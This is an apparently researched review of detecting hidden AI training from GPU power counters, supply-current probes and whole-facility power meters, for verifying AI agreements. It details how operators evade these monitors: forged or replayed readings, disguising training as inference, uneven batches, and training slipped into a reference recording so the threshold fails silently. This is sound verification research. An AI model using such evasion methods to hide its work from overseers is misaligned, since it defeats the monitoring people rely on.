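A GPU measures power by passing its supply current through a small resistor. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023), the most extensive test of these readings, examined more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and checked the physically accessible ones against an external meter. Nvidia's documentation gave an accuracy of ±5 watts, but the measured error was usually within 5% of the reading, which is up to 35 watts on an H100 drawing 700. Each chip's error was consistent, so comparisons between two jobs on the same chip were reliable.

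Timing caused larger errors. The A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averages only 25 of them, so the chip does not measure power during the other 75. Identical runs of one short program gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. When the load itself repeated every 100 milliseconds, the errors in the energy estimates had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays between repetitions, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the cycle, reduced this to below 5%. The H100 has the same gap in its "instant" reading, while its default reading is an average over one second.

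More recent work describes similar limits. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that the chip's power reading updates about ten times a second, even in instant mode. *Kareus* (2026), a method of saving energy during training, has to repeat each short piece of work for five seconds before the measurement settles. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the chip's running total of energy instead, because one-second averages hide short events. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025), which used a calibrated meter on a server with four H100s, warns that Nvidia's command-line tool for fetching the reading can also produce falsely low values.

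Other counters fluctuate too. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports that an H100's clock readings are snapshots, and that they ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 megahertz during one steady calculation. Averaging the readings over several minutes made this noise negligible.

These errors matter less for recognising training than for measuring energy, because the random forest learns from readings with the same flaws and many of its features compare readings from the same chip over time. However, the one-second average removes some information, so a load that rises and falls exactly once a second would look flat.

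Rahman and Tajdari checked the GPU's power readings by plugging a desktop computer into a meter and running 49 workloads. For ordinary workloads, the power at the wall was about 0.97 times the GPU's own reading plus 76 watts for the rest of the computer. Untampered counters therefore tracked the true power draw quite well, at least on that machine.

### Whether the readings are genuine

The results apply most directly to cloud tenants, who rent GPUs from a provider. A tenant controls its own programs, but the provider controls the operating system and can read the counters without the tenant's help. A regulator that trusts the provider could therefore use the method.

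An operator that owns the hardware has much more power. It could report invented values, replay a recording from a period of real inference, or replace the classifier with one that always outputs "inference". The result would then not depend on what the chip was doing, however accurate the original forest was.

A separate meter could expose a careless forgery. In the desktop test, some disguises kept the computer's main processor so busy that the wall meter read 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU's counters, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work. An operator could still report false readings with a believable total and a harmless-looking pattern.

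Some researchers have therefore looked for signals that don't depend on the counters. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh Monfared and colleagues assume that an adversary may control both the server and the GPU. The verifier sends the chip puzzles and times the answers. If the chip is also doing hidden computation, the answers should arrive late.

In one kind of puzzle, the GPU must find an input whose hash falls below a target value, which it can do only by trying many inputs. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chip needs 1/p tries on average. Because success depends on luck, the standard deviation of the solving times equals their average, so the verifier would need about 400 puzzles to estimate that average to within 5%. Solving times are much steadier for puzzles made of long calculations that the chip must do in sequence. Other puzzles use matrix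 multiplication so that they compete with AI work for the same circuits.

Of the researchers' tests, the one that uses the least power and slows other work the least relies on memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable times for a calculation that needs this data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's slower memory to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. The test barely slowed a language model running on the same chip, but it takes up three-quarters of a standard H100's memory, even when the operator is honest.

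These tests measure whether something is using the chip, so they suit chips that the operator declares idle. A large inference job delays the answers just as training does. An answer from another GPU of the same model also passes, so an operator could hide work on a chip declared idle by answering from a spare one. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure false-alarm and detection rates, so it is too early to compare their method with the random forest.

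Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the random forest needs to work even if the hardware's owner tries to tamper with it. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path that the operator can't alter. The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware and include a fresh random number, so that the operator can't substitute or replay them. When the server starts, it must check that the monitoring program and classifier are the approved versions. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant read paths and verified monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

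The protected path would also have to begin at the sensor. Yang and colleagues describe how hobbyists alter the current-sensing resistors on their graphics cards to exceed the cards' power limits. On such a card, secure firmware would put a valid signature on a power reading that was too low.

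## Recognising training from supply current

A sensor outside the chip avoids the problem of forged counter readings. A GPU card takes most of its power through a cable from the server's power supply, and a sensor can go round that cable without any change to the chip or its programs. Two studies from autumn 2026 tried this on an H200 to look for hidden training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained a classifier to recognise AI training. Kimpson instead recorded only permitted work and treated everything else as suspect.

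### How a coil reads a cable

Current in a wire creates a magnetic field around it. At a distance r from a long straight wire carrying a current I, the strength of the field is:

B = μ₀ I / (2πr)

A GPU drawing 30 amperes creates a magnetic field of about 100 microteslas 6 centimetres from its cable, roughly twice as strong as the Earth's.

Both studies measured the current with a Rogowski coil, a long, thin spiral of wire that bends into a loop around the cable. A change in the current changes the magnetic field around the cable, which induces a voltage in the coil. The voltage is proportional to how fast the current is changing, so the probe's electronics add it up over time to recover the current. The loop has to enclose only the wires that carry current to the card, because the return wires carry an equal current the other way and the two fields would cancel.

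A steady current induces no voltage in the probe's coil, so the probe can't distinguish a GPU drawing a constant 300 watts from one drawing a constant 600. It responds only to changes that repeat between 34 times and 30 million times a second, so it can't directly detect iterations, which repeat about once a second. But the fast ripple in the current grows and shrinks as the work changes. Researchers therefore calculate the ripple's strength in successive 2-millisecond frames, and the resulting curve, called the envelope, follows the iterations.

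As with any off-chip sensor, the verifier would need to protect the probe and its cable, and would probably have to stay on site. The probe also measures only one quantity, though very quickly, while the chip's own counters measure nine quantities once a second.

### Earlier monitoring of malware and cryptomining

For more than a decade, researchers have used physical by-products of computing to watch for unwanted programs, usually on machines that can't run antivirus software. In *WattsUpDoc* (2013), Clark, Ransford and colleagues put a small resistor into a wall outlet and measured the power used by two computers, one that mixed intravenous liquids in a pharmacy and one that controlled equipment in an electricity substation. They trained a classifier on five-second pieces of normal and infected activity. It was right at least 94% of the time on the kinds of malware it had seen in training.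 On unfamiliar malware, it was right 84% of the time on one machine and 91% on the other.

Clark and colleagues excluded attackers who design their software to evade power analysis. A verifier has to worry about exactly those attackers.

*EDDIE* (2017) describes a monitor that learns only how a device's normal programs behave, without examples of malware. Loops in a program repeat at regular intervals and produce peaks at particular frequencies in the device's electromagnetic emissions, and the monitor raises an alarm when the peaks change. It could detect extra activity lasting a few milliseconds. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began a similar programme called *LADS* in 2015 and has since completed it. Its aim was a separate device that confirms from such emissions which software a machine is running.

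This work depends on the machine doing a few predictable things. *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage* (2026) models normal behaviour on one device and uses the model to monitor others. It covers only embedded systems with a dedicated task, such as military communications equipment, and assumes a fixed clock speed. A data-centre GPU, by contrast, changes its clock speed constantly and runs whatever its operator loads.

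The closest precedent on GPUs is *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used a three-dollar magnetic sensor on the outside of a computer's case to detect cryptocurrency mining programs that criminals install on other people's computers. Mining repeats one short calculation, called a hash, and the GPU starts these calculations in large sets. The paper's example is an older gaming GPU with 28 processors that each hold 800 calculations, so a set contains 22,400. At 33 million hashes a second, the GPU starts a new set 1,473 times a second, and each set produces a peak in the magnetic field.

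The detector caught 98.6% of mining on average across 14 GPU models, and its false alarm rate was below 0.7% on every model. The permitted work included games, video processing and neural network training. When Xiao and colleagues trained the detector on one GPU model and tested it on the other 13, detection fell to 83.3%. Detection also fell, to less than half of the mining, when a demanding graphics program ran at the same time and slowed the miner by more than 79%.

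Both problems recur with AI training, and an operator also has physical control of the building, which these criminals lacked. Xiao and colleagues assume an attacker who breaks in over the internet and can't touch the sensor.

### Why the optimiser update stands out

In a training iteration, the forward and backward passes are mostly large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy and draw a heavy, fairly even current. The optimiser update, which inference lacks, needs only a little arithmetic per weight, but the chip must fetch every weight and its gradient from memory and write the new weight back. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this phase, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle much of the time and draw less current.

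The update therefore appears in the recording as a short dip with a different mix of frequencies from the phases around it. In every phase, almost all the variation is below 20,000 Hz, and the phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz. The share of variation above 20,000 Hz is 1.5% during the update and about 0.4% during the forward pass, the backward pass and inference.

Signals that change slowly need fewer readings a second, so cheaper equipment can record them. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

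### Teaching a classifier what training looks like

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on one H200. They ran inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 publicly available language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion weights. The three kinds were fine-tuning of the whole model, light fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several batches before each update. Ten runs of each combination of model and workload gave 680 recordings. The other 250 covered 25 states without AI work, such as sorting, copying data and sitting idle.

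They calculated 30 features from each recording, 22 describing the mix of frequencies and eight describing the rhythm of the envelope. None depends on the absolute size of the current. Two random forests then sorted the recordings in the same two steps as in the study of on-chip counters.

The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen during its own training, compared with 55% for labelling every recording "training". Inference and training used the same batches and the same length of text, so the classifier couldn't rely on differences in the size of the job. However, the inference consisted only of reading text, as a chatbot does with a prompt, and did not include generating answers, which is a large part of what commercial servers do.

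### Disguises and their cost

The researchers also recorded four ways of disguising training as inference, with ten runs of each on all 17 models, for another 680 recordings. They tested three versions of the classifier. They trained the first only on ordinary work. They trained the second on three of the disguises as well and tested it on the fourth, to represent a verifier whose opponent invents a new disguise. They trained the third on all four disguises, but on other models.

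| Disguise | Detected, trained on ordinary work only | Detected, disguise unfamiliar | Detected, model unfamiliar | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing light fine-tuning with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |
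| The same, with an extra test for the update | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% confidence intervals and reflect variation between models. The slowdowns are for four of the models, relative to ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

The current-based classifier had more difficulty with an unfamiliar disguise than with an unfamiliar model. The difficult disguise combined light fine-tuning with inference, which was also the hardest disguise for the counter-based classifier. Because light fine-tuning changes few weights, its update takes up only about 1% of a five-second recording and hardly affects the features, which summarise the whole recording.

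The extra test looks for the update directly. It compares the quietest moment in the recording with the typical level:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current's strength) / (median strength)

If the typical strength is 10 units and the quietest 20 milliseconds average 3.2, the depth is 0.68, which was the typical value for this disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the classifier version. A GPU that pauses also goes quiet, but high-frequency noise then dominates its signal, so the test also requires most of the remaining signal to be at low frequencies.

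The figures for the extra test somewhat understate its false alarms, because the researchers chose the threshold so that the test added none on their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tried it on the rest, the test did add some.

The disguises slowed training by between 28.1% and 69.3%, so a run planned for 90 days would take between 125 and 293 days. Scher and Thiergart had worried that a state could make training resemble inference by running it about 20% slower, and argued that a well-funded violator could afford this. The disguises tested here slowed training more than that and mostly failed. But Gargiulo and Kulp don't present their four disguises as the best available, and a state that wanted a model badly enough might accept training that took three times as long.

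The most successful disguise, light fine-tuning, adapts an existing model and would be a poor way to build a new one. It is therefore more useful for evading a rule against modifying models than a rule against large new training runs.

### Checking against a recording of permitted work

Scher and Thiergart suggested a method that doesn't require the verifier to anticipate every disguise. An inspector would read the operator's code once, confirm that the chips were running a permitted program, and record their power draw while they ran it. After that, the inspector would only check that the power draw still resembled the recording, without needing access to the code. To hide training, the operator would have to make it look like that specific program, which is harder than making it not look like training.

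Baker and colleagues proposed a variation in which the verifier makes the reference recording on its own hardware. The operator then has no part in making the recording, but the pattern recorded on the verifier's chips must also match the one from the operator's chips, and chips of the same model differ slightly in speed and power.

Kimpson found no earlier test of the idea that used an outside sensor and included an operator who tries to hide work. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on the monitored chip, an H200, over several days. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts or generating answers, or the chip sitting idle. The hidden work was training, both undisguised and under five kinds of disguise.

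The detector was an isolation forest, which learns from examples of one kind only. Each of its trees divides the recorded windows by cutting at a random value of a random feature, again and again, until every window stands alone. An unusual window takes fewer cuts to separate. If h is the average number of cuts for a window, and c is the number to expect for ordinary data, the score is:

s = 2^(−h/c)

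With the standard settings, c is about 10. A typical window scores about 0.5, and one isolated after seven cuts scores a little over 0.6. Kimpson fitted 500 trees to 680 five-second windows of declared work. He then scored 340 other windows of declared work and set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of them exceeded. Neither step used data from AI training.

The detector flagged every window in which training and inference ran side by side on the chip, and at least 99.9% of the windows from each of the other disguises. On a separate test day, it flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the chip was generating answers and 0.1% of the idle ones. Only the test-day figures come from recordings that Kimpson had set aside until the end.

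### Running the check continuously

A monitor that starts a new window every second checks 86,400 windows a day. If it raised an alarm for every window above the threshold, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% would produce about 500 false alarms a day from a single honest chip. Kimpson's monitor therefore raised an alarm only when three of five successive windows were above the threshold, and cleared it after five normal windows in a row.

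The test day contained 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The monitor was in alarm during all of them, but in 47 the alarm was already on when training began, so those count as detected without having triggered a new alarm. In the other 141, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

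During 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm, which came while the chip was idle. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated answers for less than half an hour, so the test is weak evidence about a busy server. The 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate while generating answers is 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. The test day included no prompt reading, so there is no estimate of the false-alarm rate for that work.

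Kimpson also fitted a conventional classifier to labelled examples from the same chip. Like the reference check, it found all 188 episodes. It raised three false alarms in the half-hour of answer generation, while the reference check raised none, but with so little data the difference could be chance. The reference check needs much less preparation because the verifier doesn't have to collect examples of training.

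Classifiers fitted to someone else's recordings did worse. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published data and applied it to his own. The version whose training data included disguised workloads caught all three recordings in which training ran beside inference, but it labelled every window of genuine prompt reading as training. The version without disguised workloads flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading but missed one of the three recordings. There was no advance sign of which mistake each version would make. The rebuilt detector was less accurate than the original even on the original recordings (91% against 97%), so the rebuild may account for part of the problem.

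### Loud and silent failure

The check can only be as good as its reference recording. The detector learns what declared work looks like from one part of the recording, and the other part is used to set the threshold. An inspector could accidentally leave out a permitted activity, or an operator could deliberately include some training. Kimpson tested both cases and found that the effect was either obvious or not visible at all.

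A failure is loud when the monitor keeps raising alarms on honest work. Suppose the operator declares answer generation, prompt reading and idling, but the inspector records only answer generation and uses that recording for both parts of the monitor. In Kimpson's test, a monitor built this way was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless for finding violations, but the constant alarms show the verifier at once that something is wrong.

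A failure is silent when the monitor raises no alarm on honest work and also misses hidden training. Kimpson produced one by adding idle recordings to the data used to set the threshold, while the detector had been trained only on answer generation. The detector scored idle windows as more anomalous than training, which raised the threshold from 0.569 in the loud case to 0.786. Training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarm during declared work, just as a working monitor would.

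The detector also fails without warning if the reference recording contains even a small amount of training. The threshold is the score that 5% of the recorded windows exceed, so if training makes up 5% of those windows, the threshold falls among the training scores. Adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 genuine ones (about half an hour) reduced detection of the hardest disguise from 100% to zero.

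The detector was less affected by some kinds of training in the data it learned from than by others. When undisguised fine-tuning made up 7% of that data, the detector no longer flagged a separate run of the same kind, though it still caught all light fine-tuning. Training with the hardest disguise escaped detection completely only when training made up 60% of the data.

For this reason Kimpson argues that the verifier must control the recording session and make sure the operator can't train during it. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they check a warhead against a template, because they must first establish that the template is genuine.

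### Testing the monitor with known training

When a monitor raises no alarm, there may be no training to detect, or the monitor may be failing to detect it. The verifier can check by running some training openly and seeing whether the alarm goes off, a test known as a positive control. This test revealed the fault in the monitor whose threshold was set using the idle recordings. It flagged 0.17% of openly run training, while a working monitor flagged 100%.

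The same test failed to expose the monitor whose threshold 18 windows of training had corrupted. That monitor appeared to work because it still flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training, but it missed every window of the hardest disguise. Undisguised training scores well above the threshold, so it remains detectable when the threshold rises moderately. Hidden training that runs beside inference scores only slightly above the threshold, so the monitor misses it first.

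A test with known training therefore shows that the monitor can detect work about as unusual as the sample. To learn whether the monitor would catch a subtle disguise, the verifier has to test it with an equally subtle one. The verifier then has to imagine how an operator might hide training, which is some of the work the reference method was meant to avoid. It needs those examples only for testing, though, so failing to think of a disguise does not change the detector itself.

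### Drift, narrow margins and the meaning of an alarm

The method also depends on declared work looking the same from one day to the next. Answer generation was stable in Kimpson's recordings. Across five runs over five days, the detector flagged 5 of 850 windows, each the first in its run. Idling was less stable. The detector flagged 0.1% of windows on one day and 9% the next.

A reference taken on a single day was much worse than the full one, though the comparison is rough because the two used different rules for raising flags. When Kimpson used about four minutes from one run as the reference, it flagged 29% of answer generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Inspectors would have to return several times to make a usable recording.

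The margin between permitted work and disguised training was narrow. The hardest disguise to detect never scored below 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. The threshold was based on one short run of answer generation and one of idling. Resampling those runs moved it between 0.545 and 0.641, and the highest value leaves a gap of 0.017. A slightly better disguise or slightly less typical conditions might close that gap.

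An alarm means the chip is doing undeclared work, which may not be training. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared scientific-style calculations. It also flagged a run that performed every step of training but discarded the updates, so no model improved. The scores for training and other undeclared work overlap, and a higher score doesn't mean that training is more likely.

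Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, where an unexpected reading starts an inquiry but doesn't establish that the state has broken the agreement. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its work. The method therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run. Under a rule that bans only large training runs, most alarms might concern lawful work, and a classifier that recognises training would be more useful.

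### From one GPU to a data centre

Each study monitored only one GPU. The detectors might work on other chips, since the classifier based on on-chip counters transferred well between GPU models, but Xiao and colleagues' results were worse on unfamiliar GPUs.

The models were small too. Kimpson's had 168 million weights, about a twenty-fourth as many as the smallest model that Gargiulo and Kulp used. Large companies train models with hundreds of billions of weights. Training runs of that size pause while thousands of GPUs exchange gradients, and neither study recorded how this affects the current. The pauses might make training easier to recognise, or an operator might find ways to use them to hide it.

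No operator in these experiments adapted to the detector. Kimpson chose his disguises in advance and left out the mixture of light fine-tuning and inference that had been hardest to detect in the earlier studies, so his perfect detection record is not comparable with the 48% to 88% that Gargiulo and Kulp reported for that mixture. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that can run any code it likes on its chips, which would be a much harder opponent.

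The measurements are also incomplete, because the probe misses the current that the card draws through its slot on the server's main board. Kimpson's equipment also lacked a filter to remove signals too fast for it to sample properly, which show up as false slower signals. These false signals made up at most 0.32% of the recorded variation during training, but they could have been up to 13 times as strong as the genuine signal while the chip was idle and drawing little current. Idle recordings helped to set the threshold, so better equipment might change it.

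A real operator would also have far more to declare. Kimpson's reference covered three activities of one model, while a commercial provider may serve dozens of models, update them often, and have customers whose demands change by the hour. Each new workload would need its own supervised recording, or it would set off alarms. The inspector would have to read the operator's code for each one, and the recordings might reveal details of the models. Kimpson did not measure how the size or cost of the reference grows with the number of declared workloads.

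A site with 100,000 GPUs would need 100,000 probes if each GPU's cable had its own. Xiao and colleagues believe that one magnetic sensor in the middle of a server could cover all its GPUs, but they tested only computers with a single GPU. With eight chips behind one sensor, an operator could train on one while the other seven did declared work, and the sensor would record the sum of their signals.

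## Recognising training from a facility's power

A verifier could put one meter on the cable that feeds a whole building instead of a probe on every GPU. The meter could still reveal a large training run, because the run makes thousands of chips raise and lower their power use at the same time.

### Why a whole site's power rises and falls

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large training job on H100 servers. A GPU can draw close to its maximum power while it computes and close to its idle power while it waits for gradients from other GPUs. Because the GPUs work in step, these swings add up, and a whole data centre's power can oscillate by tens of megawatts. Most of the variation in the readings repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second.

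The power pattern differs between training runs. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes brief dips when the GPUs synchronise, bursts of high power separated by short idle gaps, and a steady square wave. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that power also drops steeply when a run saves a copy of the model, then recovers tens of seconds later. The institute, which studies data-centre reliability, says inference does not create similar patterns.

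### Why grid engineers worry about it

Generators in different regions of a power grid can oscillate against one another, and so can the heavy parts of a single turbine's shaft. A load that pulses at the same frequency makes the oscillation grow. Choukse and colleagues put the natural frequencies below 1 hertz for long transmission links, at about 1 to 2.5 hertz between neighbouring power stations, and from about 7 hertz upwards for turbine shafts. In January 2019, a source of about 200 megawatts at a faulty power station in Florida drove an oscillation that stopped only when operators took the unit out of service.

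Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a report for the US Department of Energy, report that training iterations cause power oscillations at 0.1 to 1 hertz. These can continue for as long as the training does. Several North American grid companies have proposed limits on changes in power. American Transmission Company would keep repeated changes below 25 megawatts in any period shorter than five seconds. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, would allow 10 megawatts in five seconds, and Alberta's operator would allow 16 kilowatts in a tenth of a second.

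If power falls by 30% whenever the chips communicate, a run that draws 100 megawatts would swing by 30 megawatts and break all three limits. A run on 10,000 H100s, which together draw about 7 megawatts, would swing by about 2 megawatts. It would meet the first two limits but not Alberta's.

Grid operators already have instruments fast enough to record the cadence. Phasor measurement units report voltage and current at a point on the grid, typically 30 or more times a second. In a simulation by Chatterjee and colleagues, one of these units measured a 1-hertz oscillation as accurately as a full recording of the electrical waveform did.

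Oscillations that are too fast for an instrument's reporting rate can be recorded at the wrong frequency and size. In October 2024 a cryptocurrency-mining data centre in Texas produced an oscillation of about 23 hertz and 50 megawatts, but a phasor unit reporting 30 times a second recorded it as about 7.5 hertz and 25 megawatts. This effect, called aliasing, could also make Kimpson's probe record a false slow signal.

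### Simulating a training site

Researchers had used power to recognise programs on supercomputers before anyone proposed it for AI agreements. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes how to identify the programs running on a whole rack with a single power sensor, without assuming that the rack runs only one. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) cites earlier work that classified jobs by their power use, and invites others to improve on its own classification methods. A verifier also has to consider an operator who reshapes the load to hide training, and Kimpson and colleagues designed their facility-power detector with such an operator in mind.

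They had no recordings from a real training site, so they simulated one. The training part of their model comes from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who developed it to study the stability of the grid. The length of iteration i, in seconds, is:

T_i = 1 / [f₀ × g_i × (1 + ξ_i)]

Here f₀ is the run's base rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 iterations a second, and ξ_i is a random change, typically about 10%, that differs for each iteration. The site draws high power for 55% to 80% of each iteration, then about 30% less while the chips communicate.

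Kimpson and colleagues added g_i, which makes the cadence wander. In a real cluster, one overheated GPU or congested cable can slow the whole run for anything from tens of seconds to hours. The factor changes from one iteration to the next like this:

g_i − 1 = 0.98 × (g_(i−1) − 1) + ε_i

The term ε_i is a random disturbance. After a slowdown, g_i moves 2% of the way back towards 1 each iteration, so the effect of a disturbance fades over about 50 iterations. If the basic cadence is 1 hertz and g_i falls to 0.9, iterations lengthen from 1 second to about 1.1 seconds.

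The main job takes 90% of the simulated site's peak computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The simulated honest site runs inference instead of the main job but keeps the small runs. The detector therefore has to find one large rhythm among several weak ones. The simulated inference has random fluctuations, slow swells and short bursts when prompts arrive. It is deliberately noisy, with more variation than training at the relevant frequencies but no steady rhythm.

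### Following a cadence that wanders

The simplest way to find a rhythm is to calculate how much of the variation in power occurs at each frequency and look for a peak. One test of this kind, a matched filter, caught 98% of simulated training runs that had no added drift, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught 59% when the cadence wandered by 0.1 hertz and 23% at 0.4 hertz. A wandering cadence spreads the variation across many frequencies, so it produces a low, broad hump instead of a peak. Another fixed-frequency test, which needs an almost perfect rhythm, never caught more than 3%.

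Kimpson and colleagues therefore used Viterbi tracking, a method from passive sonar, in which a listener picks out ships by their sound. Physicists later adopted it to search for gravitational waves. The tracker cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the variation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, spaced 0.0625 hertz apart, and calculates the contrast L of each:

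L = ln (variation at this frequency / median variation in the frame)

A contrast of 0 is typical, and a contrast of 3 means about 20 times the typical variation. The tracker then looks for the best path, which contains one frequency from each frame. A path gains the contrast at each frequency it visits and loses one point for each 0.0625-hertz step it takes between frames. If N is the number of frames and k_j is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, the score is:

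V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Suppose a recording has only four frames and three frequencies, and the cadence rises slowly. Each cell below gives the contrast, followed in brackets by the best total of any path that ends there:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 1 (5) | 3 (10) |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0 (0) | 3 (5) | 3 (8) | 1 (9) |
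| 0.8750 Hz | 3 (3) | 1 (4) | 0 (4) | 0 (7) |

In frame 2, the best path to 0.9375 hertz comes from 0.8750 and totals 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The highest total in frame 4 is 10. Tracing it back gives a path that starts at 0.8750, spends two frames at 0.9375 and ends at 1.0000. Dividing 10 by the four frames gives a score of 2.5. A path confined to one frequency would score at most 1.75, at 0.9375 hertz. The tracker keeps only the best total for each cell, so it does not have to list the roughly 10^49 possible paths through a real recording.

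Inference also has a strongest frequency in each frame, but that frequency jumps around between frames. If it moved six steps from one frame to the next, a path that followed it would lose 6 points and gain about 3. The best path therefore changes frequency only a little, and most of the contrasts along it are ordinary. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

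### What the meter needs

When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected every run if the cadence wandered by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of runs at 1.5 hertz, the largest wander tested. An idealised test given the exact frequency patterns of the simulated training and inference detected every run.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% when each reading averaged a full second. Averaging over a full second hides a one-second cycle, as it does in the H100's default power counter.

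The tracker takes two readings a second, so it detects the fastest cadences only through aliasing, which makes them look slower. A meter that filtered out such false frequencies would need about 3.4 readings a second to detect the same cadences. The Texas event is a reason to prefer the filtered meter, because an unfiltered one could also record a 23-hertz oscillation from other equipment as something close to a training cadence.

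An operator's existing power records may be too coarse. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site whose power monitoring system reads critical equipment as often as every three seconds, which is fast enough to protect the circuits but too slow for the tracker.

The tracker could also miss slow training cycles, because it starts at 0.3 hertz and Chatterjee and colleagues' range for training goes down to 0.1 hertz, or one cycle every ten seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. Their method does not cover training in which the chips no longer work in step.

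### Eight disguises and the strongest one

The simulated dishonest operator knows the detector, its threshold and the type of meter, but can't tamper with the readings. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways for this operator to reshape the load. Some changed the timing of iterations or moved the cadence, while others softened the rises and falls or mixed training with other work. Seven of the eight hid a large share of recordings from the fixed-frequency tests, up to 88%. The tracker caught at least 95% of recordings in 43 of the 46 settings. Adding idle time hid up to 24% of recordings from the tracker, but at that setting training took 159% longer.

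The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each iteration. It did not reduce throughput, because the chips never sat idle. One version hid 55% of five-minute recordings from the tracker and another hid 73%. Adding up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of using only the best one, raised detection from 45% to 61% for the first version and from 28% to 36% for the second.

Although the chips process text just as fast under this disguise, the model learns less from it. A standard formula gives the progress from one update, as a fraction of the most that any single update could achieve:

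progress = B / (B + B_noise)

B is the amount of text in the batch, and B_noise is roughly the amount beyond which more text adds little. In the small test model, B_noise was about 14 units of text. An update on 8 units makes 8/22, or 36%, of the maximum progress, and an update on 32 units makes 32/46, or 70%. The larger batch uses four times as much text for less than twice the progress, so a run with very uneven batches wastes computation.

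The researchers measured this waste by training a language model with 30 million weights. To reach the same result as ordinary training, the version that hid 73% of recordings needed 93% more computation, and the version that hid 55% needed 267% more. Retuning the training settings reduced the 93% only to 81%. With 93% more computation, a run planned for 90 days would take about 174 days on the same chips. Large commercial models have thousands of times as many weights as the test model, and the extra computation needed at that scale could be quite different.

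### Watching for a day

To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues combined the scores of its five-minute recordings. For each recording they calculated p, roughly the share of inference recordings that scored at least as high, and turned it into a multiplier:

e = 1 / (2√p)

The verifier keeps a running total that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor after each recording. A recording that scores higher than 99% of inference recordings has p = 0.01 and multiplies the total by 5. A middling recording, with p = 0.5, multiplies it by about 0.7. The verifier raises the alarm when the total passes 1,000, which would take five recordings in a row at p = 0.01. At an honest site, the chance of the total ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, assuming that the scores of successive honest recordings are independent. There were three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days.

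Of 200 simulated runs that used the more effective version of the disguise, the test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It caught every run that used the other version within six hours. Watching for longer would help with almost none of the 13% still undetected after a day, because their totals did not grow on average. Whether a run went undetected depended heavily on its cadence, so the disguise works better for some training runs than for others.

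### Loads that look like training

The tracker detects a persistent rhythm, whether or not training causes it. Kimpson and colleagues tested five simulated loads that were not training but had a similar cycle. These included a non-AI program that repeats a calculation, an inference service whose requests arrive in regular waves, and a run that goes through all the steps of training and then discards the result. Three classifiers, which are more complex than the tracker and use other features of the signal, labelled each load as training in at least 97% of recordings.

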